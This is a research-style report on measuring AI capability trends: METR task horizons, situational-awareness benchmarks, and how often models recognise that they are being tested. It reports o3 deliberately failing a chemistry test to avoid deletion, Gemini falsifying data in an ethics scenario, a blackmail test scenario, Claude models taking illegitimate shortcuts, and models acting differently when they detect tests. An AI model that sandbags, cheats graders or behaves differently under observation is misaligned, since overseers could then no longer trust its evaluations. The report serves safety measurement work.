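The fitted *f* is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in METR's collection is therefore not much harder for AI than a two-minute one, and moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting success on the rest. The curve did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without success, but it had fitted a separate curve to each model.

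The new curve substantially changes the horizons of models that METR placed between 2 and 15 minutes, which are models of GPT-4's generation. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's own intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their estimates of each model's ability, *a*, match METR's published horizons almost exactly when put on METR's scale. METR's chart may therefore show ability better than it shows time. Their objection affects the level for older models but not the growth rate on the chart. It does, however, weaken the idea that each doubling of task length is an equal step.

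How difficulty changes with task length also matters for any attempt to raise the ceiling on measurable horizons. If difficulty flattens out again somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons would shoot up after a small gain in ability, but if it rises steeply, they would stall while models kept improving. METR's usual fit can't detect either pattern.

### What a success curve leaves open

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't support the conclusion that an agent's risk of making a fatal mistake falls as it gets further into a task. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk per minute of work fitted METR's data well, which could explain why success falls as tasks get longer. He later concluded that the risk falls during a task.

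An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent's chance of still being on course halves every ten minutes in half of all tasks, and every ten hours in the other half. The agent then passes 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but it appears to fall with time because the agent fails nearly all the riskier tasks by the one-hour mark, leaving only a small drop in the pass rate between one hour and two.

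Zhao proves that whenever a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising risk within tasks could produce exactly the same curve. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 70 minutes and its 50% horizon is 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth.

Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if task length were all that mattered. Much of the variation in success must therefore come from differences between tasks. Zhao used this agreement between attempts to study METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure declines during a task. The results suggested a rising risk for several of the strongest models, but in the newer task collection this pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

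Even that reading is valid only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic with the small open model Qwen3-8B. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. The gap was larger for a second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. For both models, the largest part of the gap came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. It is unknown whether METR's software tasks show the same effect.

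None of this changes a model's horizon or its doubling time, but it does mean that a manager can't use the horizon to decide how often to check on an agent during a long job.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's new results came out on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research and development, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, and the exponential trend continued.

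Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the news site The Information. According to these figures, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with nearly sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days.

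These figures are second-hand and rounded, and the change of tasks may explain part of the difference between the two rates. They fit the impression that progress in 2026 was faster than expected. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest task horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week.

Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

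The gap appears even larger in AI companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

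The comparison is with extrapolations, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. OpenAI likewise reports that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. For anyone who wants to know about ordinary research work, this is the most serious objection, because it affects both the level and the growth rate.

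### Horizons without written reasoning

METR lets its agents reason in writing up to their token limit. Researchers have also measured a horizon for problems that a model must answer immediately, without written reasoning. This second horizon matters for safety because people supervising a model can read its chain of thought, but not the reasoning it does without one.

In June 2026, this horizon was about 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Researchers later suggested 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. Both this horizon and METR's are measured in human working time, yet a working week is 60 to 160 times longer than 15 to 40 minutes.

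The task horizon given for Astra is little more than an informed guess, because the tests had too few hard questions. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer ones gave a horizon of two and a half hours with no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Critics questioned the assumption because Astra might well solve some two-hour problems. They thought it safer to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

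An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, and the researchers believe that growth has sped up since June. Astra is clearly better at this than GPT-5.5. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 77% on competition mathematics, up from 39%. But GPT-5.5's interval covers the whole range suggested for Astra, so the number of doublings is very uncertain. The number also depends on which problems the researchers include, since Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another agent's actions.

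## How much better have models become at questions about themselves and their situation?

In June 2023 the best model correctly answered 61% of a standard set of questions about itself and its circumstances, and by November 2025 the best score was 85%. On a second test, which requires a model to act on what it works out about its situation, Google's models made little progress during 2025 and clear progress in 2026. Both records are much less complete than METR's record of task horizons. The first has no entry after November 2025, and the second consists mostly of Google's reports on its own models.

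### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in July 2024, in *Me, Myself, and AI*. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* puts its size at more than 12,000 questions, slightly below the 13,000 usually given. The questions fall into seven categories, which test whether a model can:

- answer factual questions about language models, including itself
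- judge which things in the world it could affect
- predict its own behaviour
- tell whether a piece of text comes from training, testing or ordinary use
- recognise text that it wrote
- follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is
- control its output in ways that imitating human writing wouldn't teach it

To give two invented examples, a question in the second category might be whether a chatbot could directly affect the user's next message or tomorrow's weather during a conversation. An instruction in the sixth might be to reply in French if the reader is a language model and in Spanish if the reader is a person. A model could understand that instruction and still fail, because it also has to recognise that the first condition applies to itself.

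All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance. For many tasks, the researchers set the human baseline by asking people to answer as if they were language models, since a person can't truthfully answer questions about being one. Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, was still far below the baseline on some tasks. This baseline measures how well people understand a language model's position, not how well they know themselves, so passing it wouldn't mean that a model is more self-aware than a person.

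### The scores from 2023 to 2025

TakeOverBench uses SAD-mini, a shorter multiple-choice version, because running the full dataset takes too much computation. Its table covers 23 models. The ten below include every model that set a new record from GPT-4 onwards, along with some that scored lower than earlier models.

| Model | Developer | Date | SAD-mini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | June 2023 | 47% |
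| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 2023 | 61% |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 66% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | July 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 85% |

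The best score rose by 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, about 10 points a year. The weakest of the 23 models, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 39%. The low scores in the table are less impressive than they look, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

Progress appears to have slowed when measured in points, but to have sped up slightly when measured by the relative fall in wrong answers. The best score rose by 14 points in the 15 months up to o1-preview and by 10 points in the 14 months after it. Over the same two periods, the share of wrong answers fell by 36% (from 39% to 25%) and then by 40% (from 25% to 15%). Changes of one or two points mean little, because the table gives no confidence intervals.

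The release date explains only part of a model's score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 have version dates in the same month but are 14 points apart, the same gap as between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Anthropic announced three sizes of Claude 3 on the same day in March 2024, and they scored 54%, 61% and 67%, with the largest model scoring highest. A trend line could therefore be steep or flat depending on the mix of large and small models tested. Including only models that set a new record reduces this problem but leaves five data points.

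DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is the most striking exception. It was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming, yet it scored 19 points below o1-preview and no better than Claude Instant 1.2, a cheap Anthropic model from August 2023. Either R1 knew unusually little about its own situation or the test understated what it knew, for example because R1 didn't give its answers in the expected form. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. If the first explanation is right, reasoning at length doesn't by itself give a model much knowledge of its situation.

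It isn't clear who produced each score, because TakeOverBench doesn't attribute them individually and gives the dataset's own website as the place to verify them. Laine and colleagues can't have tested o1-preview, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Opus 4.5 for their paper, because all four came out after it. The later tests may have used different prompts or settings, which could account for a few of the points between the older and newer models.

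The website also misdates the whole Llama 2 family, listing it under 24 February 2024 although Meta released it in July 2023. None of the Llama 2 models held the record, so the error doesn't affect the rise from 61% to 85%, but it would distort a trend fitted to all 23 models.

TakeOverBench's record also has large gaps. R1 is the only model listed between September 2024 and July 2025. The newest OpenAI models are o1-preview and o1-mini, so o3 and GPT-5 are missing. In April 2026, the record still ended with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's task horizons more than doubled between that model and Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, but without a SAD-mini score for Opus 4.6, we can't tell whether self-knowledge rose too.

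### Google DeepMind's eleven challenges

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a different kind of test in 2025. It consists of eleven challenges in which an AI agent has to work out something about its own setting and use it to reach a goal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one challenge, Max Tokens, in which the task requires a longer output than the agent's configuration lets it write at a time. To succeed, the agent has to notice that its output is being cut off, trace the problem to its own settings and change them.

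A model could answer every factual question about token limits and still fail Max Tokens, because it might never try to work out why its output keeps stopping. The challenges therefore test the second half of the definition of situational awareness, the ability to use what one knows, more directly than SAD-mini does.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, solved 3 of the 11 challenges. Google DeepMind gave it 50 attempts at each, with a scaffold that prompted it to reason and reflect. Overall it performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two challenges, Read Logs and Approved Directories, and lower scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro on some others.

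This result is low compared with the SAD-mini results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79% of the SAD-mini questions correctly, but a newer model, whose results on the challenges were broadly similar to Gemini's, solved only about a quarter of the challenges. Models evidently knew facts about themselves well before they could use them.

Google DeepMind regards this part of its testing as exploratory and has not tied it to fixed criteria for acceptable risk, but it still relied on the low scores when judging the risk from Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at situational awareness or at avoiding detection. The evidence for that conclusion would be weaker if the challenges understated what the model could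 do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a much better result, with a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently: Max Tokens, Context Size Mod and Oversight Frequency. The model's performance on other challenges was inconsistent.

| Model | Result published | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 of 11 challenges solved |
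| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Almost 100% on three challenges that earlier models hadn't solved consistently |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No separate result; Google relied on the result for 3.7 Flash |

Gemini 3 Pro's three successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro's three new ones may not add up to 6 of 11, because the two reports may use different standards. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. Under a rule like that, an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 50 attempts, though it would be nowhere near solving it consistently. So a model's count could change a great deal with the rule, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

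The testers also switched to Deep Think mode for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which the model reasons longer before it answers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. The names Max Tokens and Context Size Mod suggest that both challenges involve limits in the agent's own settings. If so, both scores could have risen just because the model began checking its configuration when something went wrong.

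Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the model as stronger on situational awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gives no number. According to the card, the model can tell when it is in a testing environment but can't get around the test's restrictions. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so within six months a cheaper model had overtaken the company's most advanced one on this ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed below the threshold for situational awareness and stealth in the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

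By October, Google had moved on to Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups its capability thresholds for research automation and misalignment under loss of control. It also has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By then, Google's testers were treating a model's ability to recognize tests both as something to measure and as a possible problem for other measurements.

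### Self-knowledge that developers teach

Developers have commercial reasons to teach a model about itself, because users ask chatbots who made them, how recent their information is and whether they can open a web page, and wrong answers are embarrassing. A few thousand training examples about a model's name, maker and limits could raise its score on factual questions about itself without making it better at working out an unfamiliar situation.

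Laine and colleagues found signs of this effect. Chat models, which have had post-training as assistants, did better on the dataset than the same models with only pre-training, but no better on general knowledge. General-knowledge scores also predicted only part of the differences between models on the dataset.

The Llama 2 scores on SAD-mini show no consistent effect of chat training. It raised the largest version's score from 50% to 51% and the middle version's from 42% to 49%, but lowered the smallest version's from 47% to 39%. The average over the three sizes was the same for the chat and pre-trained versions. This suggests that SAD-mini is a noisy way to detect the effect of post-training. It doesn't overturn the finding on the full dataset, which rests on more questions and more models.

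Pre-training may raise scores too. Text from 2025 includes millions of pages about how people build, test and use chatbots, far more than a model trained on text from 2021 would have seen. The dataset has also been available since 2024, so its questions, or discussions of them, may be in the training data of newer models. In that case, part of the rise from 67% to 85% would reflect prior exposure to the questions.

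A model that has learned from its training examples that developers test it before release could act on that fact, just as it could if it had worked the fact out for itself. But its ability to recite facts about itself is little evidence of whether it would notice an unusual situation, such as a test disguised as ordinary work. The eleven challenges are harder to pass by reciting facts, though a developer could train a model on similar tasks.

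### Little room left at the top

If the best score kept rising by 10 points a year from 85% in November 2025, it would reach 100% around the middle of 2027, though faulty questions would probably keep it below that. The trend in percentage points therefore has to flatten soon, even if models keep learning more about themselves. Converting the scores to log-odds gives a scale with no upper limit, but the test would still need harder questions to measure much further improvement.

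Questions about a model's circumstances can also go out of date. Suppose a 2024 test includes the question "Can a chatbot send an email by itself?", with "no" in the answer key. In 2026, an agent connected to an email account would be marked wrong for correctly answering "yes". Any such questions would lower the highest score a well-informed model can get.

Models still score well below the maximum on the eleven challenges, but there are too few challenges to measure gradual progress, which TakeOverBench gives as a reason for preferring SAD. Passing one more challenge raises the score by about 9 percentage points. If we treat the eleven as a random sample of all the challenges someone could have written, a result of 3 out of 11 is compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 57%. The average success rate across all attempts would show smaller changes, but it would still depend heavily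 on which eleven challenges the researchers chose.

### Why so few models have scores

TakeOverBench considered other tests, including SA-Bench and AwareBench, but found that only SAD and Google DeepMind's challenges directly address safety concerns. Neither has a regularly updated public leaderboard, so the same models can't be tracked on both for long. Gemini 3 Pro and its successors have results on the challenges but no SAD-mini score, while Opus 4.5 has a SAD-mini score but no published result on the challenges.

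Google DeepMind doesn't run a new safety evaluation for every model either. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is sensible when the tested model is the more capable one, because the other is then unlikely to be more dangerous.

The reasoning is weaker when a new model's assessment relies on its predecessor's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the company found no meaningful new capabilities or material gains over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the areas its safety framework covers, and concluded that the new model was also unlikely to reach any threshold. The same card describes advances in software engineering and work by agents. Changing one's own configuration to get past a limit is partly a software skill, so these advances might well help a model with the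 challenges.

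## How often do models recognise that they are being tested?

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use when asked, but they usually raise the possibility of a test much less often on their own. The rate also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has four published rates, from 2.8% to 16%. Recognition matters for every other measurement because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently, and not always better.

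### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct way to measure test recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. If the model answers yes or no, researchers can count the correct answers. If it gives a probability that the transcript is from a test, they usually calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

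Suppose a model estimates the probability of a test at 90%, 70% and 40% for three test transcripts, and at 60%, 30% and 20% for three real ones. The test has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of a test and a real transcript, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. The curve in AUC plots the share of tests caught against the share of real transcripts mistaken for tests, as the probability cut-off changes. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model with an AUC of 1 could still rate most real conversations as probable tests.

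The second way is to count how often a model raises the possibility that it is being tested while it works on another task. Usually another AI model reads the chain of thought and flags these passages. The count misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, but it avoids suggesting the idea to the model by asking about it.

OpenAI also counts a broader category called metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use. A model that reasons about which automatic checks its program has to pass is metagaming, even if its reasoning does not address whether it is being tested, so metagaming rates are different quantities from evaluation-awareness rates.

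The third way is to look for the distinction in the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and average the numbers for each kind:

*direction = average activity on test prompts − average activity on real-use prompts*

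They then measure how strongly a new prompt's activity points in that direction, and calculate an AUC from the results. This tool is called a linear probe. A high AUC shows that the information is present in the model in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

### What models answer when asked

The Situational Awareness Dataset, on which models' overall scores have risen steadily, includes 400 questions that test whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. Half show messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and half show prompts from three collections of test questions. Most of the models that Laine and colleagues tried scored around or below chance on these questions. A long explanation of how tests differ from real use helped only a few of the more advanced models.

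The early result understated what the best models of 2024 could do, partly because of how the question was worded. A researcher whom Laine mentored read GPT-4o mini's reasoning and found that it often misunderstood the question. When the researcher asked more plainly whether each prompt was an evaluation prompt or a deployment prompt, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better than chance, while older models still didn't.

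A second version tested whether models could act on the distinction, for example by replying in one language to test prompts and in another to real ones. Models strongly tend to reply in the language of the prompt, so the researcher compared each score with a control in which an imaginary coin flip decided the language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the control and could also classify the prompts. GPT-4o could classify them but didn't beat the control. Claude 3 Sonnet beat the control even though it classified prompts no better than chance. Asking a model to classify prompts can therefore miss an ability that shows in its behaviour.

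*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) is a much broader test, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including well-known benchmarks, real conversations and records of agents at work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. This means that, given one test transcript and one real one, the model would rate the real one as more likely to be a test about 17% of the time, roughly twice as often as people would. Both models and people did better on records of agents than on chats.

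The models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for. This ability is more useful for influencing the result than just recognising a test, which doesn't reveal which behaviour will score well.

### Does recognition grow with model size?

If recognition grew predictably with size, developers could estimate how aware a model would be before building it. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported such a pattern. They used probes on 15 openly available models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The strength of the signal followed a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the signal by the same amount:

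*signal = c × size^k*

They measure the signal as the distance between 0.5 and the AUC of the best layer. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a power law could hold only over a limited range of model sizes. They also suggested that the law could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That goes well beyond their evidence, because a model can represent the difference between a test and a conversation without deceiving anyone.

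The law is also based on few model sizes in most families. Chaudhary and colleagues name five Gemma 3 models, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS. That makes ten, so the total of 15 appears to include some Qwen 2.5 models, which they left out of their main analysis. The Qwen models didn't follow the trend, and earlier research had suggested that they had seen benchmark questions in training.

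In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) restored the Qwen models and tested six sizes of Qwen, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The probes used the same 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset as the earlier study. Manek also asked each model directly whether the prompts were tests.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Accuracy when asked |
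|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |
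| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 52% |

These results do not resemble a power law. The probe score goes up and down as the Qwen models get larger and falls as the Gemma models get larger. With 400 prompts, the sampling error is about ±0.05, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.69 between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models is probably real. The smallest Llama model has the strongest internal signal, but it does no better than chance when asked, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

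Manek checked whether the Qwen models might have memorised the questions. Given the first 60% of a question, they were no better than the other families at reproducing the rest, and the questions were not unusually predictable for any of the models. That weakens the case for leaving Qwen out, although the checks can't rule out that the models were trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

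The layer with the strongest signal was about 96% of the way through the network in the 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but only 2% to 3% of the way through in the two largest. Manek suggests that small models may rely on local clues that take many layers to combine, while larger ones represent the distinction as a general property of the prompt. Testing this would require changing the models' internal activity and observing how their answers change.

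The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one used Gemma 3 and the other Gemma 2. They also measured differently. Chaudhary and colleagues counted layers that ranked the prompts in reverse, since an AUC of 0.2 is as far from 0.5 as an AUC of 0.8, while Manek reports only the highest AUC. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but Manek's results are still strong evidence against a law that holds for every model family.

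We can infer little about frontier models from either study. The real messages and the benchmark questions differ in style, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing chat from exam questions. The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't run probes on the leading companies' closed models.

### How often models bring it up themselves

Most of the evidence on closed models comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The table pairs each new model with an older one if the same tester measured both. Apollo Research is a company that tests models for deception.

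| Model and date | Tester and measurement | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI, tests correctly identified | 72% (previous Opus) | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI, awareness disclosed | 11% (previous Opus) | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Apollo, awareness of an alignment test mentioned | 43% (a GPT-5.5 version) | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI, awareness in a sabotage test | – | 3.2% |
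| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI, awareness after sabotage had already begun | – | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, awareness in simulated coding work | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% |

In the Claude figures, which IAPS takes from Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than the older model but disclosed this less often. If the models disclosed their awareness only in tests they had recognised, the older one did so in about 15% of those tests and Opus 4.6 in about 3%. However, a model may recognise more tests when asked than it would notice unprompted, which could explain part of the gap between recognition and disclosure. Similarly, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked.

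The fall from 43% to 16% for OpenAI's models is just as hard to interpret. Apollo points out that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness may have been harder to see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when Sol was told to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, it managed this in only 1.3% of chains around 5,000 tokens long. That makes systematic, deliberate hiding unlikely, but training could still have made Sol mention being tested less often without any intent to hide it.

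In OpenAI's own tests, the metagaming rate rose slightly from GPT-5.5 to Sol at the same level of reasoning effort. Sol's rate was especially high on coding tasks that OpenAI had made impossible to complete, and very low in simulations of ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic test, based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agents. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the model being tested continue from there, while another AI model simulated the computer system's responses. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both models had the same tasks and simulator. However, a model that writes more reasoning has more chances to mention a test, so differences in reasoning length could explain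 some of the increase.

In the original work, which wasn't a test, the rate was 0.76%. This is only a rough estimate of how often models raise a false alarm, because the original work came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check of realism, in which an AI judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair. The judge wrongly chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

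Reasoning about tests and grading, or metagaming, seems to grow without anyone aiming for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models. Metagaming increased during parts of the reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI also saw a slight overall increase during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with large differences between datasets.

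### Why the rates do not form one trend

In the only test that covers both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate of awareness more than tripled from Sol to Astra. Plotting one figure per model from the table could wrongly suggest a steady fall, from 43% for GPT-5.5 to 16% for Sol and 9.6% for Astra, because the figures switch from Apollo's tests to OpenAI's simulation between Sol and Astra.

Recognition rates differ between tests partly because some tests are easier to spot. A scenario about a made-up company on the verge of a scandal looks more like a test than one that continues somebody's actual coding job. A newer model can also seem less aware than an older one only because testers have built scenarios that are harder to spot, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse at recognising tests.

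Monitors also differ in whether they flag a model that states it is in a test, wonders whether it might be, or suspects that its surroundings are simulated. The measured rate also depends on how much of the model's reasoning the monitor can read. AISI had the full chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the older GPT models it used for comparison. A remark about testing that appears only in the full chain of thought would raise Sol's rate but not theirs.

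We can't simply add answers to direct questions to the same series either. An AUC of 0.83, an 80% share of tests identified and a 9.6% rate of unprompted remarks measure three different things. The 80% figure also comes without a false-alarm rate, so we can infer little from it about how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Measuring a trend properly would require asking every new generation of models the same question about the same mix of test and real transcripts. The benchmark by Li and colleagues has roughly this design. The most informative evidence so far is a handful of before-and-after comparisons, too few to calculate a growth rate. The two clearest increases are from 72% to 80% in identifying tests and from 2.8% to 9.6% in simulated coding work.

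### How recognition changes other scores

An invented example shows how recognition can distort a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and 2% of the time when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is:

*0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%*

If a newer model had the same tendencies but recognised 95% of tests, it would score 2.4%. The developer would report an improvement of a third, although both models misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

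According to Google DeepMind, a Claude Opus system card reports less misaligned behaviour when the model mentions that it is in a test. When researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it mentioned tests less, misaligned behaviour rose. The second result is stronger evidence that recognising a test reduces misaligned behaviour, because the researchers intervened instead of just comparing cases, though altering a model's internal activity can have side effects.

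Claude Fable 5.2 may be a more recent case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming environment with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

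Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so its good results may partly reflect an ability to spot traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Capability scores can be too low for a similar reason. IAPS describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for this behaviour by giving it a reason to answer incorrectly, and found no drop in accuracy.

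Recognition can also make a model look worse. Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to behave badly. In one, a company's AI discovers that an executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which makes blackmail possible. Gemini often reasoned that such a scenario was artificial, but overall it behaved unethically nearly as often when it reasoned this way as when it didn't.

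Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a safety test or a trap, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role in a simulation. In one case it called a scenario an AI ethics test but still falsified the data, remarking, "Oh my god, this is an incredibly clever puzzle!"

Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that models behave at least as well in safety tests as in real use. If some models behave worse in tests, the rate of misbehaviour in a test can't be treated as a minimum for the rate in real use.

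OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a similar gap in six models. During long tasks, all six handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles less well in safety tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

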